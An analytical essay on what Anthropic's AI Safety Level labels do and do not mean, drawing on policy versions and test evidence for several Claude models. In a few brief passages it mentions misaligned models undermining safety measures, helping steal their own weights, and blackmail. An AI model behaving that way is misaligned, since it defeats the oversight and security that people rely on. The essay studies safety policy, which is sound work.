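A danger rating should have risen when Anthropic judged a model too dangerous to release widely, but the ASL label did not. In April 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely because of this ability, Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available. It offered the model only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity.

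The most cautious release decision Anthropic had yet explained in a system card did not change any ASL label. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had stopped determining which level each model required when it adopted version 3.0 of the policy two months earlier, so there was no higher level for it to assign.

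The policy could not have required the restriction, because it had no separate threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was not yet clear where to set a threshold or what protections it should require. It also thought that, by the time a model had the ability, there might be evidence that stronger standards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same ability. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview for four categories of risk: known types of chemical and biological weapon, novel ones, misaligned models and automated research. It examined hacking in a separate section.

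It is reasonable to leave hacking out of the thresholds, because someone who finds a flaw can repair it or exploit it, so the harm depends heavily on who gets the model first. Anthropic's restricted release gave defenders access first, and the 2025 policy had already mentioned phased releases and different levels of access as possible responses. But Anthropic had not committed in advance to restricting such a model, and no hacking threshold prevented it from releasing Claude Mythos Preview to everyone. Anyone who inferred from the unchanged label that the danger had not changed would have missed the risk that most influenced the decision to restrict the release.

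Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour is also hard to express as one danger rating. Anthropic called the model its best-aligned by essentially every available measure, but judged the risk from misaligned actions to be higher than for previous models, though still very low. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that a more capable model can do more harm when it fails. A model can therefore misbehave less often and still pose a greater risk, even under the same protections.

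The announcement of November 30, 2026 covered more than one model. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had paused general releases of new advanced models and moved early training of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay proactive. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), no specific security incident or concern had prompted the delay, and Amodei wanted the company to meet "a higher standard of safety".

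Scripps News mentions no change to an ASL label, and the pause gave Anthropic no reason to make one. The pause applied to models Anthropic had not yet released, whereas ASL now refers only to protections on existing models. Anthropic planned to use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that would better protect model weights. ASL Standards include measures like stronger weight protection, but Anthropic can now improve its protections without giving them a new ASL number.

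In the same essay, Amodei called for governments to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". His test, like the 2025 policy's, is whether the protections keep up with what a model can do. A danger rating based on capability alone would leave out the protections.

### Taking a higher level to mean a safer model

The name "AI Safety Level" can also lead to the opposite mistake. A higher safety level sounds like an achievement, so a reader might assume that an ASL-3 model is safer than an ASL-2 model. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds* comes close to this reading. It says that Anthropic "grades its models" on the ASL scale and that the models were then at ASL-2, "meaning they meet baseline safety". The article does not claim that a higher level is safer, but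 readers who take ASL-2 as a passing grade would naturally infer it.

"Baseline" accurately describes the protections, but it is a mistake to treat it as a result the models achieved. If anything, the lower level is more reassuring about a model's ability to help with weapons, since Anthropic applies ASL-3 when it cannot rule that ability out.

A higher level does mean a safer product if the model stays the same. Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections should be harder to misuse for biological weapons, and harder to steal, than Claude Opus 4 with only the ASL-2 protections. This comparison helps someone judge whether Anthropic was right to add the protections, but it doesn't help a customer choose between two models, because the models themselves also differ.

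Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 are an example of that choice. Anthropic released them together, the first under ASL-3 and the second under ASL-2. Claude Opus 4 had stronger safeguards against helping with biological weapons, but it was also more capable of giving that help. In Anthropic's alignment tests of both models, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to do much better. It gave harmful responses to 1.01% of simple prohibited requests, slightly below the 1.24% for Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards, although the margins of error overlap. These results give little support for choosing Claude Opus 4 because level three sounds safer than level two.

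## Reading the label as a measured capability

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because its tests could not show that the model was safely below a set threshold for how much it could help someone build a weapon. At launch, Anthropic had not decided whether the model was above that threshold. Writing that the model "reached ASL-3" treats the label as a test result showing that it was. Anyone who cites the label as proof that an AI model can help a novice make a biological weapon is claiming more than Anthropic did.

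### How Anthropic decides

Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic settles a model's protections in five steps:

1. It compares the model with the last one it examined fully. A new full examination is due if the model does as well on automated tests in risky subjects as the earlier one would have done with at least four times the training computation. It is also due if six months of improvements in adapting and prompting models have accumulated.
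2. It tests the model and asks whether the model is unlikely to reach a Capability Threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available ways of improving a finished model.
3. If it can show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold, it keeps the ASL-2 protections.
4. If it cannot show this, it acts as though the model had passed the threshold and applies the ASL-3 protections.
5. Alongside the fourth step, it checks that the model is far enough below the next thresholds not to need ASL-4.

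Anthropic has to prove only that a model is below a threshold, never that it is above one. In a footnote, Anthropic says there may be "a substantial period" when models receive the stronger protections despite being "not demonstrably close" to the threshold, because it cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

Under another footnote, a model found to be just barely below the threshold stays at ASL-2, although the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training until the ASL-3 measures are ready. An ASL-2 model could therefore be more capable than an ASL-3 model if Anthropic had a clear result for the first and an unclear one for the second.

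The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. As in medical screening, a low score on a rule-out test clears the model, but a high score only leaves the question open. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it requires consistent success on harder tasks. Rule-in tests usually involve trials with human participants and are much harder to run. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, which could not have shown that a model had crossed a threshold.

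### The tests on Claude Opus 4

One team at Anthropic tested the models and wrote a report, which a second team criticised before the company decided. The first team tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including some without safety training, and reported every version's scores. A worrying score could therefore count towards the decision even if the released version had not achieved it.

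The published evidence behind the label is almost entirely about biology, although the threshold covers all CBRN weapons. Anthropic ran its own tests only for biological weapons. For chemical weapons, it relied on analysis by government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The US National Nuclear Security Administration assessed nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish those results.

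The test closest to the threshold's wording measured how much the model helps people plan. Anthropic hired participants through two contracting firms and gave groups of eight to ten up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with extended reasoning, research tools, and its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps.

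Anthropic had decided in advance that it would consider the additional risk significant if participants with the model did at least 5 times as well as the control group, and acceptable if they did at most 2.8 times as well.

| Group | Average score | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only (control) | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

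Claude Opus 4's result was below the lower threshold of 2.8, which was acceptable. Every participant made critical errors, including those who used the model. If the label depended only on this test, the model would have stayed under ASL-2. But Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" to the threshold that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

Caution was sensible because the trial was too small to distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. If the plus-or-minus figures are treated as plain ranges, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 (50 divided by 38) to 6.3 (76 divided by 12). This overstates the uncertainty, since both averages would have to be off in opposite directions to reach either extreme, but even a much narrower range would include 2.8.

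The upper line, a ratio of 5, may have been impossible to reach in this trial. The published ratios are roughly the models' average scores divided by the control group's. If Anthropic calculated them this way, a perfect score of 100% would have given a ratio of only 4, because the control group averaged 25%. Anthropic set an alternative line at a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means the difference between the two scores, the most a model could have achieved was 0.75. The trial could have cleared Claude Opus 4, but on these assumptions it could not have confirmed that the model was over the threshold.

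Someone with a written plan is also still far from having a weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that such a trial leaves out hands-on laboratory skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. It says it is unsure how such a result translates into real attacks, and experts it surveyed disagreed about how much a lack of practical skill would hinder an attacker.

The results of two long virology tasks were more worrying. Anthropic had the models work through many steps of obtaining a dangerous virus. A score below 50% would count towards ruling out dangerous ability, a score above 80% would count towards ruling it in, and anything between would call for more evaluation. On measures that allowed five attempts, Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second. The first score passed a line intended to identify dangerous ability, which is the best support for reading the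 label as a test result.

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning the models and found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain steps toward a biological weapon. They also found errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding. Some outside testers reported that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tried before. But its dangerous knowledge about biological weapons was mixed, and it still did poorly on other important steps.

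Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold for ASL-3. It was more confident that the model did not need ASL-4 protections. The model did about as well as Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tests of creative biology and short computational tasks, and specialists thought it unlikely to give experts substantial help with new kinds of weapons.

Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said on launch day that Claude Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons, and significantly better than Google search in the trials. These comparisons show that the model was getting better at this kind of help, but the threshold depends on whether the help is great enough to matter, and Kaplan said the company did not know that for sure.

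### Why Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2

In its report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model it released before Claude Opus 4, as "sufficiently far below" the CBRN-3 threshold. When Deloitte applied its updated rubric to the earlier planning trial, participants with Claude Sonnet 3.7 did 1.53 times as well as the control group.

Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better at 1.70, and Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for this model too. Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Claude Opus 4.

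However, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, both above the 50% line for ruling a model out, so the scores alone were not decisive. The planning trial used an earlier, probably less capable version of the model. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect the results to change its decision. Elsewhere, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern, which is a stronger claim than the virology scores support.

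No single measurement corresponds to the ASL label. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the rule-out mark on one kind of test but kept ASL-2, and Claude Opus 4 received ASL-3 even though it was inside the acceptable range on another. Anthropic weighed all the evidence about each model, and its decisions look reasonable on the evidence it published, since Claude Opus 4 did better on every one of these measures.

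### Three states of evidence

Anthropic's evidence about a model and a threshold can be in one of three states, but there are only two levels to choose from.

| State of evidence | What Anthropic can show | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | The model is sufficiently far below the threshold | ASL-2 |
| Not ruled out | Neither that the model is safely below nor that it is above | ASL-3 |
| Confirmed | The model has passed the threshold | ASL-3 |

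A reader who sees "ASL-3" can infer that Anthropic had not ruled out that the model was above the threshold. The reader can't infer whether Anthropic had confirmed it, because the label is the same either way.

The middle state can include models that are probably below the threshold. Suppose a company raises its protections whenever it puts the chance that a model is over the threshold above 5%. A model with a 2% chance would stay at ASL-2, but a model with a 20% chance would get the same ASL-3 label as one with a 95% chance. If the company released ten models that each had a 20% chance, all ten would be "ASL-3 models", though it should expect only about two of them to be over the threshold.

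Such a low limit can be rational. Suppose the protections cost *C* whether or not the model needs them, and that releasing a model over the threshold without them would cause expected harm *L*. If the chance that the model is over the threshold is *p*, and the protections prevent all of the harm, they are worth having when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the harm is 20 times the cost, the limit is one in 20, or 5%. The worse the possible harm, the lower the limit, and the less we can infer from the decision about what the model can do. Anthropic's policy gives no percentage. Its test is only whether a model is "sufficiently" far below the threshold.

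Users of an online prediction market bet on how a Claude model would first qualify for ASL-3 under the 2023 definition. Settling the bet required a clear public statement by Anthropic that it had trained a model and found that it qualified. After the launch of Claude Opus 4, a participant posted Anthropic's announcement and asked whether the label settled the question. The market's creator thought it was a close call but decided that it did not, quoting Anthropic's statement that it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold. The creator would settle the market as "yes" only if Anthropic claimed to have passed its CBRN threshold before its thresholds for AI research or software engineering.

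That was the right decision, because the market was about a finding, and Anthropic had announced protections without one. The difference between the two can have practical consequences, since anyone who had bet on the label alone would have expected to be paid in May 2025.

News reports sometimes erred in the other direction. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, wrote that Claude Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold for the advanced protections. This is correct if it means that Anthropic had made no formal finding. But many readers would take it to mean that the model was below the threshold, which Anthropic had not established either. Crouse also explained that Anthropic could not rule out that the model had passed it.

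### How Anthropic's wording encourages the reading

Anthropic often attaches the level's number to capabilities when it writes about its tests. It writes of "ASL-3 capabilities", "ASL-3 risks" and the "ASL-3 bar" in the system card for Claude Opus 4, and divides its tests into those for "AI Safety Level 3" and those for "AI Safety Level 4". "Claude Sonnet 4 does not meet the ASL-3 bar" means that the tests ruled out the need for the ASL-3 protections, though it sounds as if the model scored too low to earn a grade. The shorthand avoids long phrases, and someone who knows the policy can supply the missing words, but it makes the level sound like something a model has or achieves.

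The word "required" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings here. The section of the same document on the policy's tests opens by listing the safeguards "required for Claude Opus 4" as the ASL-3 Standard. In the abstract of its report on the protections, Anthropic writes that it has "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required for this model". The policy required the protections because Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but Anthropic did not yet know whether the model's abilities required them.

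In its announcement, Anthropic described the protections as a voluntary choice and said the policy allows it to use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. It had decided to prepare them before it finished testing Claude Opus 4. But once the tests failed to rule out that the model had passed the threshold, the policy required the protections, because the fourth step applies automatically. Neither the early decision nor the later requirement depended on a finding that the model had passed the threshold.

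Anthropic went further in a February 2026 social media post, which NDTV reproduced. Anthropic wrote that by the time Claude Opus 4.5 came out, it already expected its later models to approach "our AI Safety Level 4 threshold" for automating research. The threshold was actually called AI R&D-4, and it did not require ASL-4 protections. Anthropic's own wording could therefore lead readers to think that "AI Safety Level 4" is a measure of research ability.

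### What the label meant for later models

Claude Opus 4's unresolved result affected later models. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4.1, a small update from August 2025 that met neither condition for a new full examination. Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests and kept the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, as it had for Claude Opus 4.

According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic determined that its next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, needed the same level of protection as Claude Opus 4.1, partly because it did better than Opus 4.1 on many evaluations. Anthropic again wrote that it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold. By then three models had the ASL-3 label, and that question, which first arose with Claude Opus 4, was still open for all of them.

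A model's ASL label can't be inferred from its release date. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, under ASL-2 in October 2025, after three larger models had come out under ASL-3. Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5 performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. It wrote that the model "met the ASL-3 rule-out threshold", which is easy to misread but means that the model did not need ASL-3.

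With Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic stopped calling the protections precautionary or provisional and wrote that it had implemented them because of what the model had demonstrated. It used the same wording for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026, and set that model's level by comparing it with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also under ASL-3.

| Model | Protections | Anthropic's wording | State of evidence on CBRN-3 |
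|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | ASL-2 | "sufficiently far below" the threshold | Ruled out |
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | "precautionary, provisional action" | Not ruled out |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 | "remained below the ASL-3 thresholds of concern" | Ruled out |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 | "as a precautionary measure" | Not ruled out |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 | "precautionary, provisional action" | Not ruled out |
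| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 | "met the ASL-3 rule-out threshold" | Ruled out |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ASL-3 | "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities" | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ASL-3 | "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities" | Not stated |

When Anthropic explains "demonstrated capabilities", it refers to strong performance across many evaluations, including general ones such as programming and mathematics. But the phrase sounds like a test result, and someone who began following the subject with Claude Opus 4.5 could easily think Anthropic had confirmed that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic's formal conclusions concern the next thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and it believed the model had crossed neither. By late 2025 Anthropic was focused on whether its best models needed more than ASL-3, and in explaining the decision it did not revisit whether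 they had needed ASL-3 in the first place.

Reading the label as a test result works especially poorly for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gave the model only a preliminary assessment and found that it did no better than Claude Opus 4.6 on automated tests. It also did worse than previously released models on all the CBRN evaluations. Because ASL-3 protections were considered sufficient for a stronger model, these results are good evidence that the protections were enough for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not that it needed them.

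A label can also rest on a threshold unrelated to weapons. AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, calls for ASL-3 security and a written argument about misaligned goals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded most of the scores Anthropic used as early warnings for this threshold. Anthropic said it did not believe its models fully met the threshold, but it put both measures in place anyway.

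### What ASL-3 implies about the next threshold

Under version 2.2, the label did reflect one finding about capability, an upper limit rather than a minimum. Anthropic could release a model under ASL-3 only after determining that it did not need ASL-4. A reader could therefore infer that Anthropic thought the model had not crossed the next capability thresholds, such as the ability to substantially help a state weapons programme.

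Anthropic's confidence that its models were below the ASL-4 thresholds varied between models. It said Claude Opus 4 was "substantially below" them. In a trial with Claude Opus 4.5, biology experts did markedly better than with earlier models and made fewer critical errors, though the remaining errors still made their protocols unworkable. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, but said it was less able to rule this out than it would have liked. This was partly because it did not know enough about how state programmes work, and some of that information is restricted.

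Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the scores on research benchmarks that Anthropic had used to rule out AI R&D-4, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. None of them thought it could replace a junior researcher. Claude Opus 4 had the same label, but it fell short of AI R&D-4 by a clear margin, while ruling out AI R&D-4 for Claude Opus 4.5 was a judgment call.

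### The same model with different protections

A model's protections can also change while its capability stays the same. Participants in the planning trial used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, because Anthropic wanted to measure what the underlying model could do. Customers used the same model, with the same knowledge of biology, behind the ASL-3 classifiers, from which Anthropic could exempt vetted organisations. A measured capability describes the underlying model, while an ASL label describes the protections around a particular release.

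Some commentary made this distinction. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* explains ASL-3 as the same rules that applied to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, mainly classifiers that monitor conversations. Engadget's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 is Anthropic's safest AI model yet* vaguely attributes the level to the model's "sophistication" but correctly describes the level as a set of filters.

Since February 2026, the policy has treated a model's capabilities separately from its protections, and Anthropic's first Risk Report has an appendix on what Anthropic calls "ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels". When Anthropic finds that a model has passed the current threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, the policy calls for protections at least as strong as ASL-3, so the finding and the label agree. But the label alone doesn't show that Anthropic has made that finding, because Anthropic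 can keep the same protections on a model that it hasn't found to be over the threshold.

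## Reading the label as a score out of four

News reports on the launch of Claude Opus 4 disagreed about how many levels lie above ASL-3. Axios placed the model third on a "four-point scale", while RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* called ASL-3 the company's "highest-tier safety protocol". RTTNews was right that Anthropic had nothing stronger in use, but Anthropic expected later models to need stronger protections and had never decided how many levels there would be.

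Under the AI Safety Levels of May 2025, four was not the maximum, the steps were not about equal in size, and not every model had a single number. Reading "ASL-3" as a test mark of three out of four suggests otherwise on all three points.

### No fixed top

Anthropic left the scale open-ended from the start. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it defined the levels up to ASL-3 and promised to define higher ones as it approached them, because definitions written in 2023 "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". The last row of the policy's table of levels, "ASL-5+", contains only an ellipsis. Anthropic wrote that levels beyond ASL-4 were likely, and suggested that they might cover systems that could survive for a long time against concerted human resistance or fully automate scientific research.

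Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic wrote "ASL-4+" for everything above ASL-3. A reader who drops the plus sign is left with four levels, which may be how Axios got its scale from the company's 2023 graphic. The explainer *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* also credits the 2023 policy with "defining 4 AI Safety Levels". Anthropic had defined only three, and in the row for ASL-4 it promised to define the capabilities and warning signs later. Pastor's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* is more accurate in listing ASL-4 and above as "not yet defined", though it takes its descriptions of the lower levels from the superseded 2023 text.

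By May 2025 the notation had no fixed top level. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic described a Capability Threshold as a trigger for moving from "an ASL-N Standard to an ASL-N+1 Standard", or in some cases straight to N+2 or higher, where N is the level that currently applies. For models that could dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic required ASL-4 security "at minimum" and expected that it might need something higher.

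Anthropic had written fewer than four Standards. The glossary of version 2.2 has entries for the ASL-2 and ASL-3 Standards, but none for ASL-1 or ASL-4. Even in 2023, ASL-1 involved no protections. Anthropic planned to explain what the ASL-4 Standards entailed "in a future update", but GovAI points out that it had never clearly defined them when it removed references to them from the policy in version 3.0.

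ASL-3 does not mean "three out of four", because the scale has no fixed number of levels. If we count only the Standards that Anthropic had written in full by May 2025, ASL-3 was the second of two. If we add ASL-1 and the unwritten ASL-4, it was the third of four, but there is no clear reason to include ASL-4 and leave out the levels Anthropic expected beyond it.

### Unequal steps

A higher ASL number means stronger protections, but the numbers don't measure how much stronger. ASL-3 does not mean 50% more protection than ASL-2, or three quarters of the protection a model could have.

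The security requirements show how uneven the steps are. ASL-1 required no security measures, and ASL-2 required only a technology company's ordinary precautions. ASL-3 requires protection against most non-state attackers, and Anthropic expected this to take roughly 5–10% of its employees working on security or closely related work.

ASL-4 was meant to protect the weights against states. In its 2023 sketch of the level, Anthropic wanted theft to be prohibitively costly for a state even if a significant number of employees and the model itself helped the thieves. It suggested adopting the physical security standards of intelligence agencies, such as special rooms for handling secret material. It also expected to need new security research and several years of planning. When Claude Opus 4 launched, Perrigo reported that Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to nation-state attackers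 and aimed to be able to deter them by the time it needed ASL-4.

The ASL-3 measures protect against people who misuse or steal a model. Under the sketch, ASL-4 would also have had to protect against the model itself. Anthropic wanted enough progress in safety research to argue that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe on their own. It also wanted automated checks on all use of the model, including use by its own staff, and outside audits to verify the whole arrangement.

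The possible harm also grows unevenly from one level to the next. In 2023, Anthropic defined a catastrophe by large-scale harm, such as thousands of deaths. One possible criterion for ASL-4 was that a system without safeguards could cause millions of deaths. If those figures are a fair guide to ASL-3 and ASL-4, the possible harm increases roughly a thousandfold between them.

Anthropic's later decisions suggest that going from ASL-3 to ASL-4 is a bigger step than a score of three out of four would imply. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, emphasised how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken. In that version, Anthropic kept its commitment to ASL-3 security but moved protection against theft by states into its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

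### A model can have two numbers

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set four Capability Thresholds, two for weapons and two for AI research. Each has its own requirements, so they are not points on a single scale. A threshold's security requirements can also differ from its deployment requirements.

| Threshold | Ability | Deployment Standard | Security Standard | Also required |
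|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | Nothing further |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the CBRN weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme | ASL-4 expected, contents unspecified | ASL-4 expected, contents unspecified | Nothing further |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | None named | ASL-3 | A written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
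| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling | None named | ASL-4 at minimum, possibly higher | A similar written case, expected |

"Effective scaling" in the last row combines growth in the computing power used for training with improvements in methods. Anthropic estimated that computing power for the most advanced models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from 2018 to 2024, that better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after training contributed a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give a factor of roughly 35 a year. A model reaches AI R&D-5 if two years of such progress happen in one, or look likely to. That is a factor of 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000.

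Suppose a model reaches AI R&D-4 and no other threshold. It can do a junior researcher's job, but tests rule out CBRN-3, perhaps because its developer kept most of biology and chemistry out of its training. Anthropic would have to store its weights under the ASL-3 Security Standard and write the case about misaligned goals. The ASL-2 Standard would still be enough for deployment, because only CBRN-3 requires the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

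No single ASL number describes this model well. Customers who heard "ASL-3 model" would expect the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4, which the policy would not require here. "ASL-2 model" would omit the stronger security and the reason for it, and an average of 2.5 would describe neither set of protections. "ASL-3 security and ASL-2 deployment" is accurate, but it leaves out the written case, which has no ASL number. The gap would be wider for a model that reached only AI R&D-5, which would need at least ASL-4 security but, going by the table alone, only ASL-2 deployment measures.

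Such a model may never exist, since one that could do a researcher's job would probably also know a lot of biology. But the policy also allows one Standard to be in place without the other in more ordinary cases. Anthropic considered the ASL-3 Security Standard sufficient to continue training a model, even without the Deployment Standard. It also aimed to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, or be close to it, by the time a model reached the software engineering checkpoint, but it set no such goal for the Deployment Standard.

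The ASL number that goes with a threshold could also change. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it might lower the Required Safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Two models with the same dangerous ability could therefore get different labels because of a competitor's actions.

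Anthropic's own wording made it easy to overlook the two Standards. In a summary of its tests, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 had "the same safety level as our previous Sonnet 3.7 model". This was accurate, because both models were under the ASL-2 Standards for security and deployment. Crouse called the arrangement a "tier system" and wrote of "level 3 risks", which suggests that risks are numbered to match the protections.

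### Other numbers that look like ASL numbers

Several other numbering schemes appear alongside the ASL labels, and their numbers correspond to the ASL numbers only some of the time.

| Name | What it numbers | Relation to ASL |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3, CBRN-4 | Thresholds for help with weapons, in the 2025 policy | Same number as the Standards required or expected |
| AI R&D-4, AI R&D-5 | Thresholds for automating AI research, in the 2025 policy | One higher than the minimum Security Standard |
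| CB-1, CB-2 | Thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, from 2026 | Both call for protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| RAND SL1 to SL5 | Levels of security for model weights | SL4 roughly matches the planned ASL-4 security |

The AI research thresholds are the easiest to misread, because the weapons thresholds suggest that the number gives the Standard.

CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's short names for two thresholds in the policy it adopted in 2026. CB-1 succeeds CBRN-3. CB-2 concerns weapons that would normally require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. According to version 3.4 of the policy, a model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in that specialist's place. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. The numbering restarts at one, so CB-2 is unrelated to ASL-2, and a model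 below CB-2 can still have ASL-3 protections.

RAND, an American research organisation, ranks security by the attackers it can withstand, from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states at SL5. These levels cover only the protection of model weights, not what users can get a model to do. This scale does have a top level, though GovAI reports that Karnofsky argued SL5 is not currently achievable. The names "SL4" and "ASL-4" look alike, and GovAI treats SL4 as the security standard that Anthropic used to call ASL-4. Anthropic's 2026 policy mentions SL4 as part of a recommendation to the industry, not as a description of how well Anthropic protects its current models.

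### The dispute over the promise to define ASL-4

The missing definition of ASL-4 caused an argument on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". More specifically, the policy said Anthropic would define ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained ASL-3 models. These evaluations were meant to give early warning that a model was approaching the next level.

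In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the AI industry newsletter Obsolete accused Anthropic of abandoning this promise. Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model, yet its current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the meaning of the levels had changed in October 2024. After publication, Anthropic added that the policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign evaluations Anthropic had promised.

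Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work and who was speaking for himself, rejected a similar accusation online as false. He wrote that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 for both before release. His accuser apologised and said they remembered the promise as being about thresholds rather than protections. Hubinger was right that Anthropic had thresholds and had tested for them, but AI R&D-4 was not an ASL-4 threshold, since it required only ASL-3 security. Even an Anthropic employee who knows the policy well can confuse the two sets of numbers, so it is understandable that outsiders do too.

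The two sides were partly arguing about different meanings of "define ASL-4". By May 2025, Anthropic had described abilities that would call for ASL-4 and had tests for some of them, but it had not said what the ASL-4 protections would be. The detailed version of the promise covers abilities and evaluations, and Anthropic had done much of that. The short version is broader. Anthropic used it in a passage about defining levels "and their safety measures", and it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 with their measures, so a reader could reasonably expect the same for ASL-4.

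Anthropic had also formally withdrawn the promise in its changelog on March 31, 2025, 52 days before it released Claude Opus 4. Its web page about the policy mentioned a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but not the withdrawal. Obsolete later updated its article to say that a marked-up document linked from the page did discuss the change, so the withdrawal was public but easy to miss. The withdrawal also may not settle the matter, because the 2023 deadline was the training of an ASL-3 model, not its release, and Anthropic may have started training Claude Opus 4 before it withdrew the promise.

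One reader of the article was unsure how a model that had "reached ASL-3" differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had, and asked whether a difference would mean that Anthropic had technically kept its promise. They do differ, because Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had the dangerous abilities that defined ASL-3 in 2023.

This gives Anthropic a defence, but not a strong one. The detailed promise took effect when a model triggered the ASL-3 evaluations, and in 2023 Anthropic designed those to trigger before a model became dangerous, aiming for a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. A model could therefore activate the promise without having reached ASL-3 in the full sense. We can't say whether Claude Opus 4 would have triggered the 2023 evaluations, because Anthropic had replaced them by the time it assessed the model.

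Obsolete also had a broader complaint that applies whether or not Anthropic broke the promise. It accepted that a company may revise a safety plan, but questioned the value of a commitment that the company can withdraw without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic could not simply change the policy at any time, since the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That procedure makes a hasty change less likely, but it gives outsiders no way to hold Anthropic to a promise that its leadership and board both want to drop.

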